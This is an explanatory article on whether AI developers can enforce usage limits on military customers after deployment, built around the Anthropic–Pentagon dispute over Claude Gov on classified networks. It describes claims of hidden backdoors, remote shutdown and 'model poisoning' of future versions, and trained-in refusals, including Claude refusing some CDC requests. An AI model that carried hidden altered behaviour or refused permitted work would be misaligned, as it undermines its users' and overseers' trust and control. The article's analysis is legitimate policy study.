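# Enforcing limits on military and government use of AI models, before and after deployment

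## What are usage restrictions, and how does a model reach a military customer?

Developers of large AI models sell them to armed forces and government agencies as well as to businesses and the public, often with conditions. A usage restriction is a limit that the developer sets on what a customer may do with its model, such as a ban on using it to help design weapons or conduct mass surveillance of Americans. The developer lists its restrictions in a usage policy, and a contract makes that policy binding. These restrictions are hard to enforce on armed forces because they may run the model on networks that the developer cannot reach, they keep much of what they do with it secret, and they belong to the same state whose statutes and courts determine how far the contract can be enforced. How well a restriction works therefore depends a good deal on where the model runs and who runs it.

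Much of the public detail on this comes from one court dispute between Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the US Department of War (the name the Department of Defense has used since September 2025; "the Pentagon" below). Both sides have described, in sworn declarations, how Claude reaches the military and which limits still apply there.

A model like Claude is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training adjusts these weights. *Beyond the binary*, from the Centre for Future Generations, explains that publishing the weights lets other people reuse, modify or adapt a model. A private copy lets its holder do the same. Anyone with the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model without the developer's involvement.

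A user sends the model a prompt, which is a question or instruction, sometimes with documents attached. The model generates its answer by sampling from a probability distribution rather than following predefined rules, so the same prompt can produce different answers, and some answers are confidently wrong. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) concedes both points about Claude. If the customer connects the model to tools for searching for information, running code or operating other software, it can act as an agent, working through a long task with little further input. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), from the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit), gives a military example of an agent that classifies an object as a target, determines that the criteria for engaging it are satisfied, and launches the strike.

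### Three layers of restriction

In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described three layers of protection on the commercial version of Claude. Claude Gov, which Anthropic makes for national security customers, has the same layers in a more limited form.

Training is the innermost layer. Anthropic adjusts the weights so that the model tends to decline some requests and to follow certain principles in handling the rest. The D.C. Circuit noted that Anthropic has trained Claude not to help make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, and that it also trains the model on a written "constitution" of broader values such as respect for privacy and political freedom. These tendencies are part of the weights, so they go wherever the weights go. Anthropic can also adjust them before delivery. *Claude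 Gov models for U.S. national security customers* advertises that these models refuse less when they handle classified material, and Anthropic said in its complaint that Claude Gov is also more forthcoming about military operations and threat analysis. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using an ordinary commercial Claude model, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work.

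The next layer is runtime safeguards, software outside the model that checks, records or blocks requests and answers while the model is in use. On the commercial service, these safeguards can detect activity that Anthropic considers harmful in real time and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a limited monitor that records risk scores for prompts. It cannot block anything or change how the model behaves, and Anthropic has no access to the scores.

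Anthropic's general usage policy prohibits, among many other things, designing weapons, exploiting software vulnerabilities and surveilling people without their consent, which would rule out a fair part of a defence ministry's routine work. The version that applied to Pentagon work was looser. As of January 2026, it permitted analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and certain kinds of intelligence collection, but it had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The District Court called this policy a purely contractual limit, because Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it and cannot directly see how the Pentagon uses the model.

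So on a classified network, the middle layer only keeps records. The two prohibitions depend on a contract and on whatever tendency to refuse the model learned in training. The District Court stressed how little Anthropic can do once it has handed a model over, while the D.C. Circuit stressed that Anthropic builds restrictions into the model itself and that these had already stopped Claude from doing things that government users asked for.

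### From the developer to a classified network

Claude first reached classified users through Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armed forces and intelligence agencies. In November 2024 Anthropic and Palantir announced that Palantir's AI Platform would include Claude. The model would run on a managed service from Amazon's cloud division, inside a Palantir environment that the Pentagon had accredited at Impact Level 6. Impact Levels are the Pentagon's scale for how sensitive the data on a cloud system may be. Level 6 covers classified material up to one level below top secret (SiliconANGLE, 2024). Claude was later also available in Amazon's Top Secret cloud, according to *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* (Albergotti, 2026).

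Once Anthropic has trained a new Claude Gov model, it supplies the model to the Pentagon or to a prime contractor, the company that holds the government contract and brings in subcontractors. According to undisputed evidence before the District Court, Anthropic's part in deployment ends there. The cloud providers and the Pentagon run security tests and their own evaluations, in which they give the model prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its behaviour with model baselines and human responses. Anthropic neither performs nor supervises this work, though it responds to feedback and requests. If the evaluators are satisfied, they approve the model for operational use, and it goes live inside the contractor's applications on the classified network. An official using one of these applications may barely notice the model. People at Palantir told Albergotti that language models usually make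 up 10% to 20% of any given custom application.

Integration is the step in which the customer or its contractor installs the model in the customer's systems, or connects it to them, and approves it for use. On the path just described, it comes at the end of testing. To change a Claude model, Anthropic has to train a replacement rather than update it like conventional software, and the replacement goes through the tests again before anyone may use it operationally. A developer that supplies several generations of a model therefore goes through integration several times with the same customer.

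On this route, the restrictions also reached the military through another company's contract. The Pentagon's platform partners agreed to the special usage policy, and Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the Pentagon's side of the later talks, referred to the terms of Anthropic's "existing contract with our Prime contractor".

Government deployments differ in who controls the systems the model runs on. In a developer-hosted deployment, the developer runs the model and the customer sends requests to it over a network, usually through an API (a programming interface that lets the customer's software call the model). In a customer-controlled deployment, the model runs on systems that the customer or its contractor controls, often with no connection to the internet. Claude Gov is deployed this way on the classified networks, and once it is there Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or shut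 it down.

Some arrangements are harder to classify. FedScoop described an unclassified route in which Anthropic offers its Claude application to federal workers, Palantir's FedStart programme brings it up to the required security standards, and Google's cloud hosts it. That deployment involves three companies besides the customer. Knowing who can change or stop the software is more useful than knowing who owns the computers it runs on, since Amazon's machines are used on the classified route and a developer can also rent machines for a service it runs itself.

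### The Anthropic dispute up to 26 February 2026

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude through Palantir in November 2024, and the Pentagon added Claude Gov in March 2025. For about a year, nobody at the Pentagon seems to have minded the restrictions. While they were in force, the Pentagon's vetting agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after an 18-month review. In June 2025 the Pentagon and the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole federal government, authorised Claude for the most sensitive categories of unclassified work. A court's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) records that the Pentagon offered no evidence of any security complaint from this period.

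In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (*CDAO Announces Partnerships with Frontier AI Companies*, 2025). Anthropic's was a two-year agreement and its first directly with the office. The company was to work out possible uses with the Pentagon and eventually design a prototype service. In August Michael took charge of the military's AI work. He says in SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* that he then began reviewing Anthropic's contracts and thought the terms of use too restrictive.

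The open disagreement started over a different product, GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform that gives staff access to commercial models for unclassified work. In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to it. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its usage policy there and accept an all-lawful-uses clause, which lets the government use a model for any lawful purpose, even one the developer's policy forbids. According to Anthropic, the Pentagon then extended this demand to every current and future deployment of Claude, including the classified ones where the model was already installed under the old terms.

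Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. From 4 December, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Michael. On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered the Pentagon to include "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts generally. Three days later, he said in a speech that the military would not employ models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

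A dispute over the US raid that captured Nicolás Maduro, then president of Venezuela, made things worse. Officials monitoring the raid had Claude on their screens through Palantir's software. Albergotti reported that an Anthropic official discussed the raid with a Palantir executive at a routine meeting soon afterwards. According to his report, the executive thought Anthropic disapproved and told the Pentagon. Anthropic called this account false. It remains unclear what the Anthropic official said, but the District Court treated it as undisputed that Amodei later told the Pentagon his company had no objection to that use of Claude.

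Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that the Pentagon had other suppliers who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier's technology on security grounds. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) calls the two threats contradictory, since one treats Claude as a danger and the other as essential, and offers to help the Pentagon move to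 another provider if it prefers one.

### What each side said it wanted

Amodei used "fully autonomous weapons" to mean weapons that select and engage targets with no human involved. He objected to using Claude in them because Anthropic had not trained or tested it for that purpose, and he thought no frontier model was reliable enough. He did not reject the weapons in principle. He wrote that they may prove critical to national defence, and said the Pentagon had turned down an offer of joint research on making the systems more reliable. A restriction justified this way ought to lapse once the systems are reliable enough.

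Anthropic also worried about reliability in surveillance, where Claude might gather far more about Americans than the user intended and so break the law by accident. But Amodei's main objection, which gets stronger as models improve, was that the law has not kept up with AI. The government can buy detailed records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and a capable model can assemble these scattered records into a picture of anyone's life, automatically and at scale.

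The Pentagon's first answer was that no company should dictate policies "above and beyond what Congress has passed", as Michael put it in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it's 'not democratic' for Anthropic to limit military use*. He thought existing surveillance law and Pentagon rules on autonomy were sufficient. He said he did want guardrails, as long as they suited military work.

Michael also argued that exceptions could not work in practice, because he could not predict every use of AI over the next 20 years. In podcast remarks reported by SecurityWeek, he said he had asked Anthropic about a Chinese hypersonic missile with 90 seconds to respond, and then about a drone swarm. By his account, Anthropic offered an exception each time. In a court declaration, he said Anthropic had wanted the Pentagon to call for permission in real time whenever it needed an exception. Anthropic has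 disputed parts of his version of the talks, and the District Court found no evidence that the company sought any limit on operational decisions beyond the usage policy itself. But military planners did tell Albergotti they feared building on a contractor's software and discovering in the middle of an operation that they could no longer use it.

The two sides seem to have disagreed more about surveillance than about weapons. *Anthropic CEO says AI company 'cannot in good conscience accede'* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) reports a post by the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, who said the Pentagon had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. Taken at face value, this means the Pentagon would give up little by accepting the restrictions. But Michael complained on the podcast that Anthropic "didn't want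 us to bulk-collect public information on people". Amodei wanted to exclude that collection, and if he is right about the law, much of it is lawful, so an all-lawful-uses clause would permit what the restriction would forbid. The gap on weapons looks narrower, because Michael's own examples were defences against missiles and drones, and he said Anthropic was ready to allow them.

The day after Amodei's refusal, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and Hegseth announced the supply-chain-risk designation, and the lawsuits that followed have so far split, with the District Court ruling for Anthropic in August 2026 and the D.C. Circuit upholding a separate designation by two votes to one in September, a decision that Anthropic asked the full court to rehear on 13 October, as Morse (2026) recounts in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before.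 Is Anthropic's Case Next?*

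## Why might limits be enforceable only before a model is installed?

When Hegseth demanded new terms in February 2026, Claude had been running on classified networks for over a year. Anthropic still had its contract, but the working copies of the model were out of its reach. One reading of the episode is that a developer can enforce its restrictions only up to integration, because its control over the model and its bargaining power both end there. Call this the threshold argument (a label for convenience, not an established term). It has four premises. After integration:

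1. The developer cannot see how the customer uses the model.
2. The developer cannot stop a use that it has prohibited.
3. The developer has lost the bargaining power it had while the customer was still waiting for the model.
4. Nobody else will enforce the restriction.

Therefore the developer must secure the restriction before integration or do without it.

A restriction may still be unenforceable even if one premise of the argument is false. For example, a developer that could read every prompt would still be unable to enforce the restriction if it could neither block prompts nor penalize the customer for a breach. A developer can stop a use without seeing it, because a refusal that the model learned in training works whether or not anyone at the developer is watching. Bargaining power does depend on somebody finding out about a breach, but that could be a journalist or a congressional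 committee rather than the developer.

| Mechanism | Premise it would defeat | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Usage logs or audits open to the developer | 1 (cannot see) | Deters only if a penalty follows |
| Remote attestation, a cryptographic proof from hardware of which software a distant machine is running | 1, in part | Confirms that agreed safeguards are running, not what users ask for |
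| Developer-hosted deployment | 1 and 2 (cannot stop) | The customer must accept dependence on the developer's service |
| Trained-in refusal | 2 | Imprecise, and the customer may find ways around it |
| Runtime safeguard that can block requests | 2 | On the customer's machines, the customer may switch it off |
| Withholding the next model | 3 (no bargaining power) | Works only if the customer needs that model |
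| Rival developers insisting on the same restriction | 3 | One defector is enough to undo it |
| Court enforcement of the contract | 4 (no other enforcer) | Usually comes after the breach |
| Legislative oversight or an independent review body | 4, and perhaps 1 | Needs access to classified work |

The conclusion also has a problem, because a customer agrees to a contract clause before integration but keeps or breaks it afterwards. If all four premises hold, the clause is useless once the model is installed. The developer could then only refuse to deliver, or deliver something with the limit built in, such as a model that refuses prohibited requests. But if the model still refuses after installation, the developer can sometimes stop a prohibited use, and the premise that it cannot is false to that extent. Read literally, the argument comes close to implying that developers should not sell.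 It is more useful as a claim about timing, that developers should secure whatever will keep a restriction working after installation while the customer still wants something from them.

### Does the developer really lose its bargaining power?

Limits might be enforceable only before a model is installed because the developer can still withhold it at that stage. After delivery, the customer has a working copy that the developer may be unable to take back. However, the Pentagon's growing dependence on Claude weakens this argument, because it suggests that a developer can keep some leverage after installation. Defense One (2026) reported that the Pentagon would need to re-validate replacement models to make sure they worked as the military expected, and that it was still asking its commands how much they used Anthropic's products. In Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into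 major dilemma* (2026), a senior official conceded that replacing Claude would be massively disruptive.

The Pentagon also depends on Anthropic for future models. When Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that it had no remote "kill switch", the court answered that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). The Pentagon will need new versions, and Anthropic shapes each of them in training. The court counted this against Anthropic as a source of risk, but it also weakens the argument that limits are enforceable only before installation, because a customer that needs future models still has to bargain with its supplier. Each replacement has to be integrated again, which gives the developer another chance to negotiate limits before the model is installed.

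An invented example shows how much this could matter. The numbers are illustrative and do not measure any real contract. Let p be the chance that someone detects a breach and acts on it, L the loss the customer then suffers, and B what the customer gains from the breach. A customer that cares only about its own gains and losses has reason to comply when

p × L > B.

Suppose L = 100 and B = 20. If p = 0.5, the expected loss is 50, so the customer complies. On a secret network, p might be only 0.05, which reduces the expected loss to 5, so the customer gains by breaching the limit. If the supplier can also withhold its next model, and this raises L to 500, the expected loss at the same p is 25 and the customer has reason to comply again.

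The break-even value of p is B/L, which falls from 0.2 to 0.04 when L rises from 100 to 500. A supplier that sees very little can therefore still deter a breach if it can withhold something valuable enough. But this deterrent is fragile. If p is 0.05, L must exceed 400, so losing the next model must add more than 300 to the customer's original loss of 100. In the example, it added 400. If a rival's model would replace a quarter of that, L falls to 400 and the expected loss from a breach no longer exceeds the gain.

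The other mechanisms change terms in the same inequality. Logs and audits raise p. A safeguard that blocks the prohibited use lowers B, because the customer then gains little from attempting a breach. Outside enforcers can raise p, L or both.

The inequality leaves out good faith and legal duty. An agency may comply even when p is zero, because it signed the restriction or because the law prohibits the same conduct. The inequality also treats a defence ministry as a single decision-maker, but the official who benefits from a breach is probably not the one who has to manage without the next AI model. It assumes that the supplier would carry out its threat, even though the supplier would lose revenue and might face retaliation, and that both sides would agree on what counts as a breach. Even if deterrence works on average, it does not help people whom the customer has already put under surveillance.

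Good faith may matter more than the example suggests. If Pentagon officials had thought the restrictions unenforceable, they could have left them in the contract and ignored them. Instead, they spent months trying to remove them. They may have had other reasons for this. Officials may have worried about what the model would refuse to do, or objected on principle, and one of Axios's sources acknowledged that the fight was useful for setting the tone of talks with three other developers. Still, the effort to remove the restrictions is some evidence that a signed restriction constrains the Pentagon or its contractors even when the developer cannot see how its model is used.

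A customer that depends on a model also has a reason to use force to keep it. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, cites a *Washington Post* report that commanders relied on Claude so heavily that the administration would use "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was available if Anthropic told the military to stop using it. Trump's order of 27 February gave the Pentagon six months to phase Claude out and threatened Anthropic with civil and criminal consequences if it was unhelpful in the meantime. A government can probably keep a copy it already has more easily than it can make an unwilling company train a good successor, so the threat to withhold the next model looks more durable than the threat to withdraw the current one.

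Customers can reduce either threat by the way they build their systems. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, worry that an embedded supplier has too much power over its customers. One source of that power is what they call "withdrawal leverage", meaning that once an institution has built its work around one family of models, the mere possibility that the supplier might suspend, reprice or delay access changes the bargaining. They propose treating commercial models as replaceable parts. A state-owned software layer would choose between models, apply the restrictions, keep the logs and require human approval for consequential actions. Buyers would also ask whether a mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification.

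The proposal is conceptual, and Wei and Shu report no test of it, but it suggests that integration by itself neither creates nor destroys bargaining power. A customer that builds everything around one model gives the supplier power, while one that follows Wei and Shu's advice makes the third premise true. Bargaining power also depends on the number of suppliers. Just Security's *Big Tech’s Moment of Truth on AI Safety* argues that the scarcity of frontier models gives developers leverage, but only if they use it together. By late February, xAI had reportedly agreed to let the Pentagon use its Grok model in classified settings without restrictions.

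### Who argues for which version?

The strong version says that a developer can enforce restrictions only before integration. Two commentaries come near it, though neither defends all four premises.

A Just Security article argues that once the military had embedded a model in classified work, even a company that wanted to confine it to lawful uses would have "no practical way to audit compliance." The article therefore urges OpenAI and Google to stand with Anthropic and refuse unrestricted terms, which they would do before delivering their models. It is criticizing the Pentagon's "lawful purposes" standard rather than Anthropic's two prohibitions, but the reasoning applies to both.

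Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, is equally doubtful about contracts. She calls enforcement "primarily reactive, not preventive", because a contractor that objects to a use typically has to keep performing and seek relief later, usually in money. If the contractor terminates the contract, the use has already happened. But Tillipman does not conclude that limits can be enforced only before a model is installed. She thinks technical control over a running system may prevent a prohibited use in the moment, where a contract cannot. Her example is the cloud-only service that OpenAI says it will keep under its own control. She also sees the absence of any other enforcer as a fault that should be corrected, and wants Congress and the courts to take over questions that procurement was never built to answer.

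A weaker version of the claim is that restrictions are most effective when the parties arrange them before integration. Ryan (2026), in *When the Guardrails Come Off*, bases this view on three decades of work in fragile and post-conflict countries, where he found that "accountability structures must be embedded before they are tested". He proposes that legislators create independent review bodies with security clearances and the authority to verify that safeguards are functioning in classified deployments. Enforcement would continue after integration, but the preparation would be done early. One of the people who spoke to Axios similarly described "the whole game" as building infrastructure to ensure that the deployed system is safe and having oversight afterwards of how the customer used it.

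The weaker version of the claim is much easier to defend. A developer can ask for hosting rights, logs and audits while the customer is still choosing a supplier, but will struggle to add them once the model is on a sealed network. Even early bargaining can be one-sided, though. Hegseth's January order fixed the most important term in advance, and Tillipman argues that this stance shapes every other term "before a word is drafted". She also quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who told staff he expected at least one competitor, presumably xAI, to offer to do whatever the government wanted. If he is right, a developer acting alone may also have little power before its model is installed.

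The government's version of the threshold argument is that a supplier must settle its terms before its model is installed, because any control it kept afterwards would amount to a veto over military operations. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the armed forces. Michael wrote in his memorandum supporting the supply-chain-risk designation that Anthropic wanted an "approval role in the operational decision chain". According to him, a "potentially manageable" business negotiation had become an unacceptable threat as the talks went on. In a post that MeriTalk quotes, the acting Attorney General, Todd Blanche, made unrestricted access an explicit condition of building Claude into "our sensitive systems".

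The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that filed a brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit, makes the clearest argument that timing matters. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that it cannot reasonably expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". O’Neill (2026), in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, states the institute's position that once a company is materially intertwined with national-security operations, the government may treat the company's conditions as a supply-chain concern.

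Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) says that the Pentagon may choose its contractors and negotiate its contract terms, and that the company has never challenged this. Anthropic and the Pentagon therefore both treat the contract stage as the time to settle limits, but they disagree about whether those limits still bind once the military depends on the model.

Thayer's argument about timing doesn't fit the facts of its main case well. Anthropic had settled its terms beforehand, and by its account the Pentagon reopened them. Thayer could reply that a restriction on lawful operations is a veto no matter when the parties agree to it. But then timing is irrelevant, and the objection is to usage restrictions in general. Some officials seem to have held that broader view. They told Axios that it was unworkable to litigate individual uses with Anthropic either before or after the fact. However,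 a standing prohibition requires case-by-case litigation only when someone disputes its meaning or wants an exception.

To show in the lawsuits that it was not a security risk, Anthropic had to prove that it could neither see nor stop what the Pentagon did with Claude, and so it supplied the evidence for the first two premises of the threshold argument. The government first claimed that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of an operation, but later effectively conceded that this fear was unfounded, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted. The supposed veto therefore rests on the contract, the refusals trained into the model, and Anthropic's influence over later versions. The D.C. Circuit majority found this sufficient, holding that restrictions encoded in Claude, together with a dispute over whether the contract allowed its use in an overseas operation,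 had left the Pentagon uncertain that the model would perform as needed.

### Should companies set these limits at all?

Whether a developer should set a restriction is a separate question from whether it can enforce one. The argument for leaving limits to governments is mainly about accountability. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, and Thayer concludes that the people most accountable to the public should define the terms of war. *The Non-Proliferation Trap*, from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, adds that developers undermined their own claim to set limits by spending years comparing AI to nuclear weapons. If the comparison is right, an elected government has a stronger claim than a company to control the technology.

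Built In's *Why Did the Pentagon Turn on Anthropic?* points out that a developer can change its rules faster than a government can rewrite contracts or retrain its staff, so even a slight tightening might break a workflow overnight. This is a good reason to settle the rules in advance. The concern applies less to a frozen copy on a classified network than to a service the developer hosts and can change at will.

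Just Security argues that "lawful" is too unstable a limit to rely on, because its meaning shifts with classified legal interpretations and executive discretion that neither the public nor the developer can inspect. In Anthropic's view, as Built In describes it, if a government can use procurement pressure to rewrite a developer's red lines, the developer starts to look like an arm of the state.

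The accountability argument is convincing on who should command military operations, and Amodei conceded this in his February statement, writing that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions". It is less convincing as a reason why a company must sell without conditions. Thayer allows a company to refuse the sale altogether, which would deprive the military of more than a conditional sale does. Unlike a refusal, however, a conditional sale may lead a military to rely on a product and then discover in an emergency that a condition applies. That favours restrictions that are few, clear and known from the start over ones that leave the supplier to decide case by case.

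"Elected government" is also ambiguous. Under an all-lawful-uses clause, the executive branch initially decides what the law allows, and Tillipman observes that it is often the only interpreter when the model is used. This is more troubling for surveillance of Americans than for missile defence, because the government is supposed to answer to the people it is watching. Tillipman and Ryan therefore look to legislation rather than to Anthropic or the Pentagon.

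Competition strengthens their case. According to the Takshashila Institution, the technology analyst Ben Thompson argues that the incentives to build competing models are too large for a few responsible companies to remain the technology's stewards. If only one developer imposes a restriction, an agency may just buy from another, whereas a statute on surveillance would bind the agency whichever model it bought.

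## What can a developer see, stop or change after installation?

The first two premises of the threshold argument are that after integration a developer can neither see how the customer uses its model nor stop a prohibited use. For Claude Gov, the best evidence on both is a sworn declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California took most of the technical facts in its August 2026 judgment from this declaration.

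### What Ramasamy said about Claude Gov

Ramasamy said that Anthropic cannot alter a deployed model, shut it down, read the monitor's risk scores or view the Pentagon's prompts. This leaves the contract as Anthropic's only way to limit how the Pentagon uses the model.

Some of the information Anthropic lacks already exists on the customer's side, in the risk scores. It is unclear from the judgment who reads them, if anyone does. Even if Anthropic had the scores, they would probably be weak evidence of a breach. Mass surveillance could consist of thousands of individually unremarkable requests to match or summarise records, and a score for a prompt about a target would not show whether a human approved the strike that followed. The scores might give Anthropic a reason to ask questions, but it would still need someone inside the customer's organisation to answer them.

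Ramasamy is an interested witness, because the government had accused his employer, Anthropic, of being able to sabotage military operations, and it helped Anthropic to show that it could not. But the Pentagon and its contractors control the networks and could have contradicted him if he was wrong. They offered no evidence that Anthropic could reach a deployed model. The Pentagon had told the court about an audit of its existing Anthropic technology for malicious or unintended intrusions, but it never claimed that the audit had found wrongdoing. The government's lawyers relied on Ramasamy's description of the Pentagon's testing in their own argument. Their main complaint was that Anthropic should have sent the declaration to the Pentagon instead of filing it in court. The District Court thought this made little sense, since Anthropic learned the basis for the accusations only after it sued.

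Ramasamy's declaration is good evidence about the arrangement that Anthropic, its partners and the Pentagon had set up, but weaker evidence about what is possible. Nothing he said rules out a contract that gives the developer logs or a safeguard that could block requests.

### How Anthropic came to ask about the Maduro raid

Anthropic has no direct view of how the Pentagon uses Claude, but it can hear about that use indirectly. The one documented case is the raid that captured Nicolás Maduro on 3 January 2026, which came up in conversation with Palantir rather than in any log or alert.

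Accounts of what the Anthropic official said in that conversation have shifted. In his memorandum of 2 March, Emil Michael wrote that "Anthropic leadership" had questioned a use that the contract clearly permitted. In a declaration two weeks later, he attributed the remark to one unnamed executive speaking to a software vendor. The D.C. Circuit described a dispute over whether the contract's prohibitions barred the use of Claude in an ongoing operation. Anthropic suggested to that court that the episode was a misunderstanding. Bot Mutiny notes, however, that press reports Anthropic itself put into the record said the company had raised concerns with Palantir.

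The District Court found nothing in the government's record to show whether the executive was worried about Claude's ability to do the job, the operation's legality or morality, or something else. The difference matters because any supplier might ask whether its product could do a task it had never been tested for, without trying to enforce a restriction. Michael also identified no step that Anthropic took to stop the use. Any contractual dispute seems to have been brief, since Michael thought the terms allowed the use and Dario Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to it.

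The timing is also disputed. Michael said the remark came "during a time of active military operations", which suggests that a supplier interfered while troops were in the field. According to press accounts, the conversation took place at a routine meeting after the raid, when it could no longer have affected the outcome.

In either account, Anthropic was relying on a contractor to be willing to talk about an operation that was already world news. If an analyst quietly ran Americans' location records through Claude, there would be no news coverage to prompt such a conversation. The prime contractor is better placed to notice, because it builds the applications and often has staff working alongside the users, but it has the most to lose by reporting its customer.

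A developer can also learn how its model is being used when users complain about refusals. After Claude refused requests at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, Anthropic learned something about what the agency was trying to do while fixing the problem. The developer doesn't get this information if the user rewords the prompt instead of complaining, and a user on a classified network may not be free to describe the refused prompt to anyone at Anthropic.

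Michael also gave the questions about the raid as one of his reasons for the supply-chain-risk designation. He wrote that the episode "raised material doubts as to whether they would cause their software to stop working", according to the appeals court's opinion as quoted in Bot Mutiny. Other developers and contractors could reasonably conclude that they should ask fewer questions and share less information. If they do, less information will pass through the only channel by which Anthropic is known to have heard about a military use of Claude.

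### From a feared shutdown to a feared update

The government's account of what Anthropic could do to a deployed model changed within a month. In a memorandum of 2 March, Michael wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if it felt that someone had crossed its red lines. He also warned of hidden backdoors and of "drift", meaning that Claude might degrade as Anthropic introduced new data. In his declaration of 17 March, he called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leadership would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation.

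Ramasamy answered three days later, in a filing that predates the one cited in the August judgment. *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026) quotes him as writing, "Anthropic has never had the ability to cause Claude to stop working." He added that the company lacked the access needed to disable the technology.

On 24 March Michael signed a second declaration. According to the District Court, he no longer claimed in it that Anthropic might interfere during an operation and discussed only the risk in model updates. In later briefs the government went further, saying that real-time access to a deployed model "is not DoW's true concern". It now described the danger as "model poisoning", in which Anthropic would secretly alter the next version before delivery so that the model followed the company's own moral and policy judgments.

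The District Court counted this change as one sign that the official reasons were a pretext. The same judgment also gives some support to a more charitable reading. The judge wrote that the original risk assessment rested on "a core misunderstanding" of how the technology works, and officials who learn that they have misunderstood something ought to change their account. Both readings can be true. Michael may have been honestly wrong about the kill switch and still have been looking for a way to justify a decision that Pete Hegseth had already announced.

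The revised accusation is more useful for the threshold argument than the original. Under the revised accusation, Anthropic cannot access or change the copy the Pentagon is running, but it has power over the model through training, before delivery. The revision also leaves out the claim that a deployed model can drift, which Ramasamy's evidence contradicts. A deployed Claude model takes in no new training data from Anthropic and cannot "degrade or change" on its own.

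The government conceded in the District Court that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, and the judge observed that many suppliers of defence software could try to hide an unwanted function in an update. The government also produced no evidence that the Pentagon's own tests of each new model would miss a planted flaw. The tests might still miss one, in Claude or in the models the Pentagon is buying instead, because testers can only try the prompts they think of and a flaw may appear only under rare conditions.

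Early in the case, the D.C. Circuit asked both sides whether Anthropic could affect its models "before or after the models, or updates to them, are delivered", a question that went beyond the kill switch, according to the law firm Jones Walker. The firm expected the technical case for the designation to fail if the appeals court read the evidence as the District Court had. The majority upheld the designation without finding that Anthropic could reach a deployed model.

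### How much depends on the form of deployment?

Claude Gov on a classified network is one of several arrangements. The table compares four arrangements by what the developer can do once the customer is using the model. "Government cloud" here means part of a commercial cloud that the provider reserves for government work.

| Form of deployment | See use | Filter requests | Change the model | Withdraw it |
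|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer-hosted | Yes, within the agreed privacy terms | Yes | Yes, at any time unless the contract says otherwise | Yes |
| Government cloud | Depends on who operates the service; for Claude Gov, no | Only if the developer operates the service or supplies a working filter with the model | If another company operates the service, only by supplying a replacement | Depends on who operates the service; for Claude Gov, no |
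| Customer-controlled and offline | Only if the customer hands over logs | Only through software supplied in advance, which the customer may be able to remove | Only by supplying a replacement | No |
| Openly published weights | No | No | Can publish a new version, but old copies keep working | No |

The developer-hosted row has the best evidence that enforcement happens. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it had cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, giving up several hundred million dollars in revenue, and had shut down state-sponsored cyberattacks that tried to abuse Claude. These are the company's own claims, but a developer could do these things only if it knew who its customers were, could detect at least some of what they did, and could end their access.

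Anyone who can give the developer orders can also force it to withdraw a hosted model. eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* reports that on 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the White House issued a 90-minute ultimatum and the Commerce Department forced the models offline. A military customer could see that episode as a good reason to insist on its own copy. Anthropic could not have complied with a similar order for the Claude models on the Pentagon's classified networks.

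The government-cloud row has many conditions because what the developer can do there depends on who operates the service. OpenAI has promised to keep its cloud service under its own control in an attempt to retain most of the powers in the first row, but how well this works depends on the contract.

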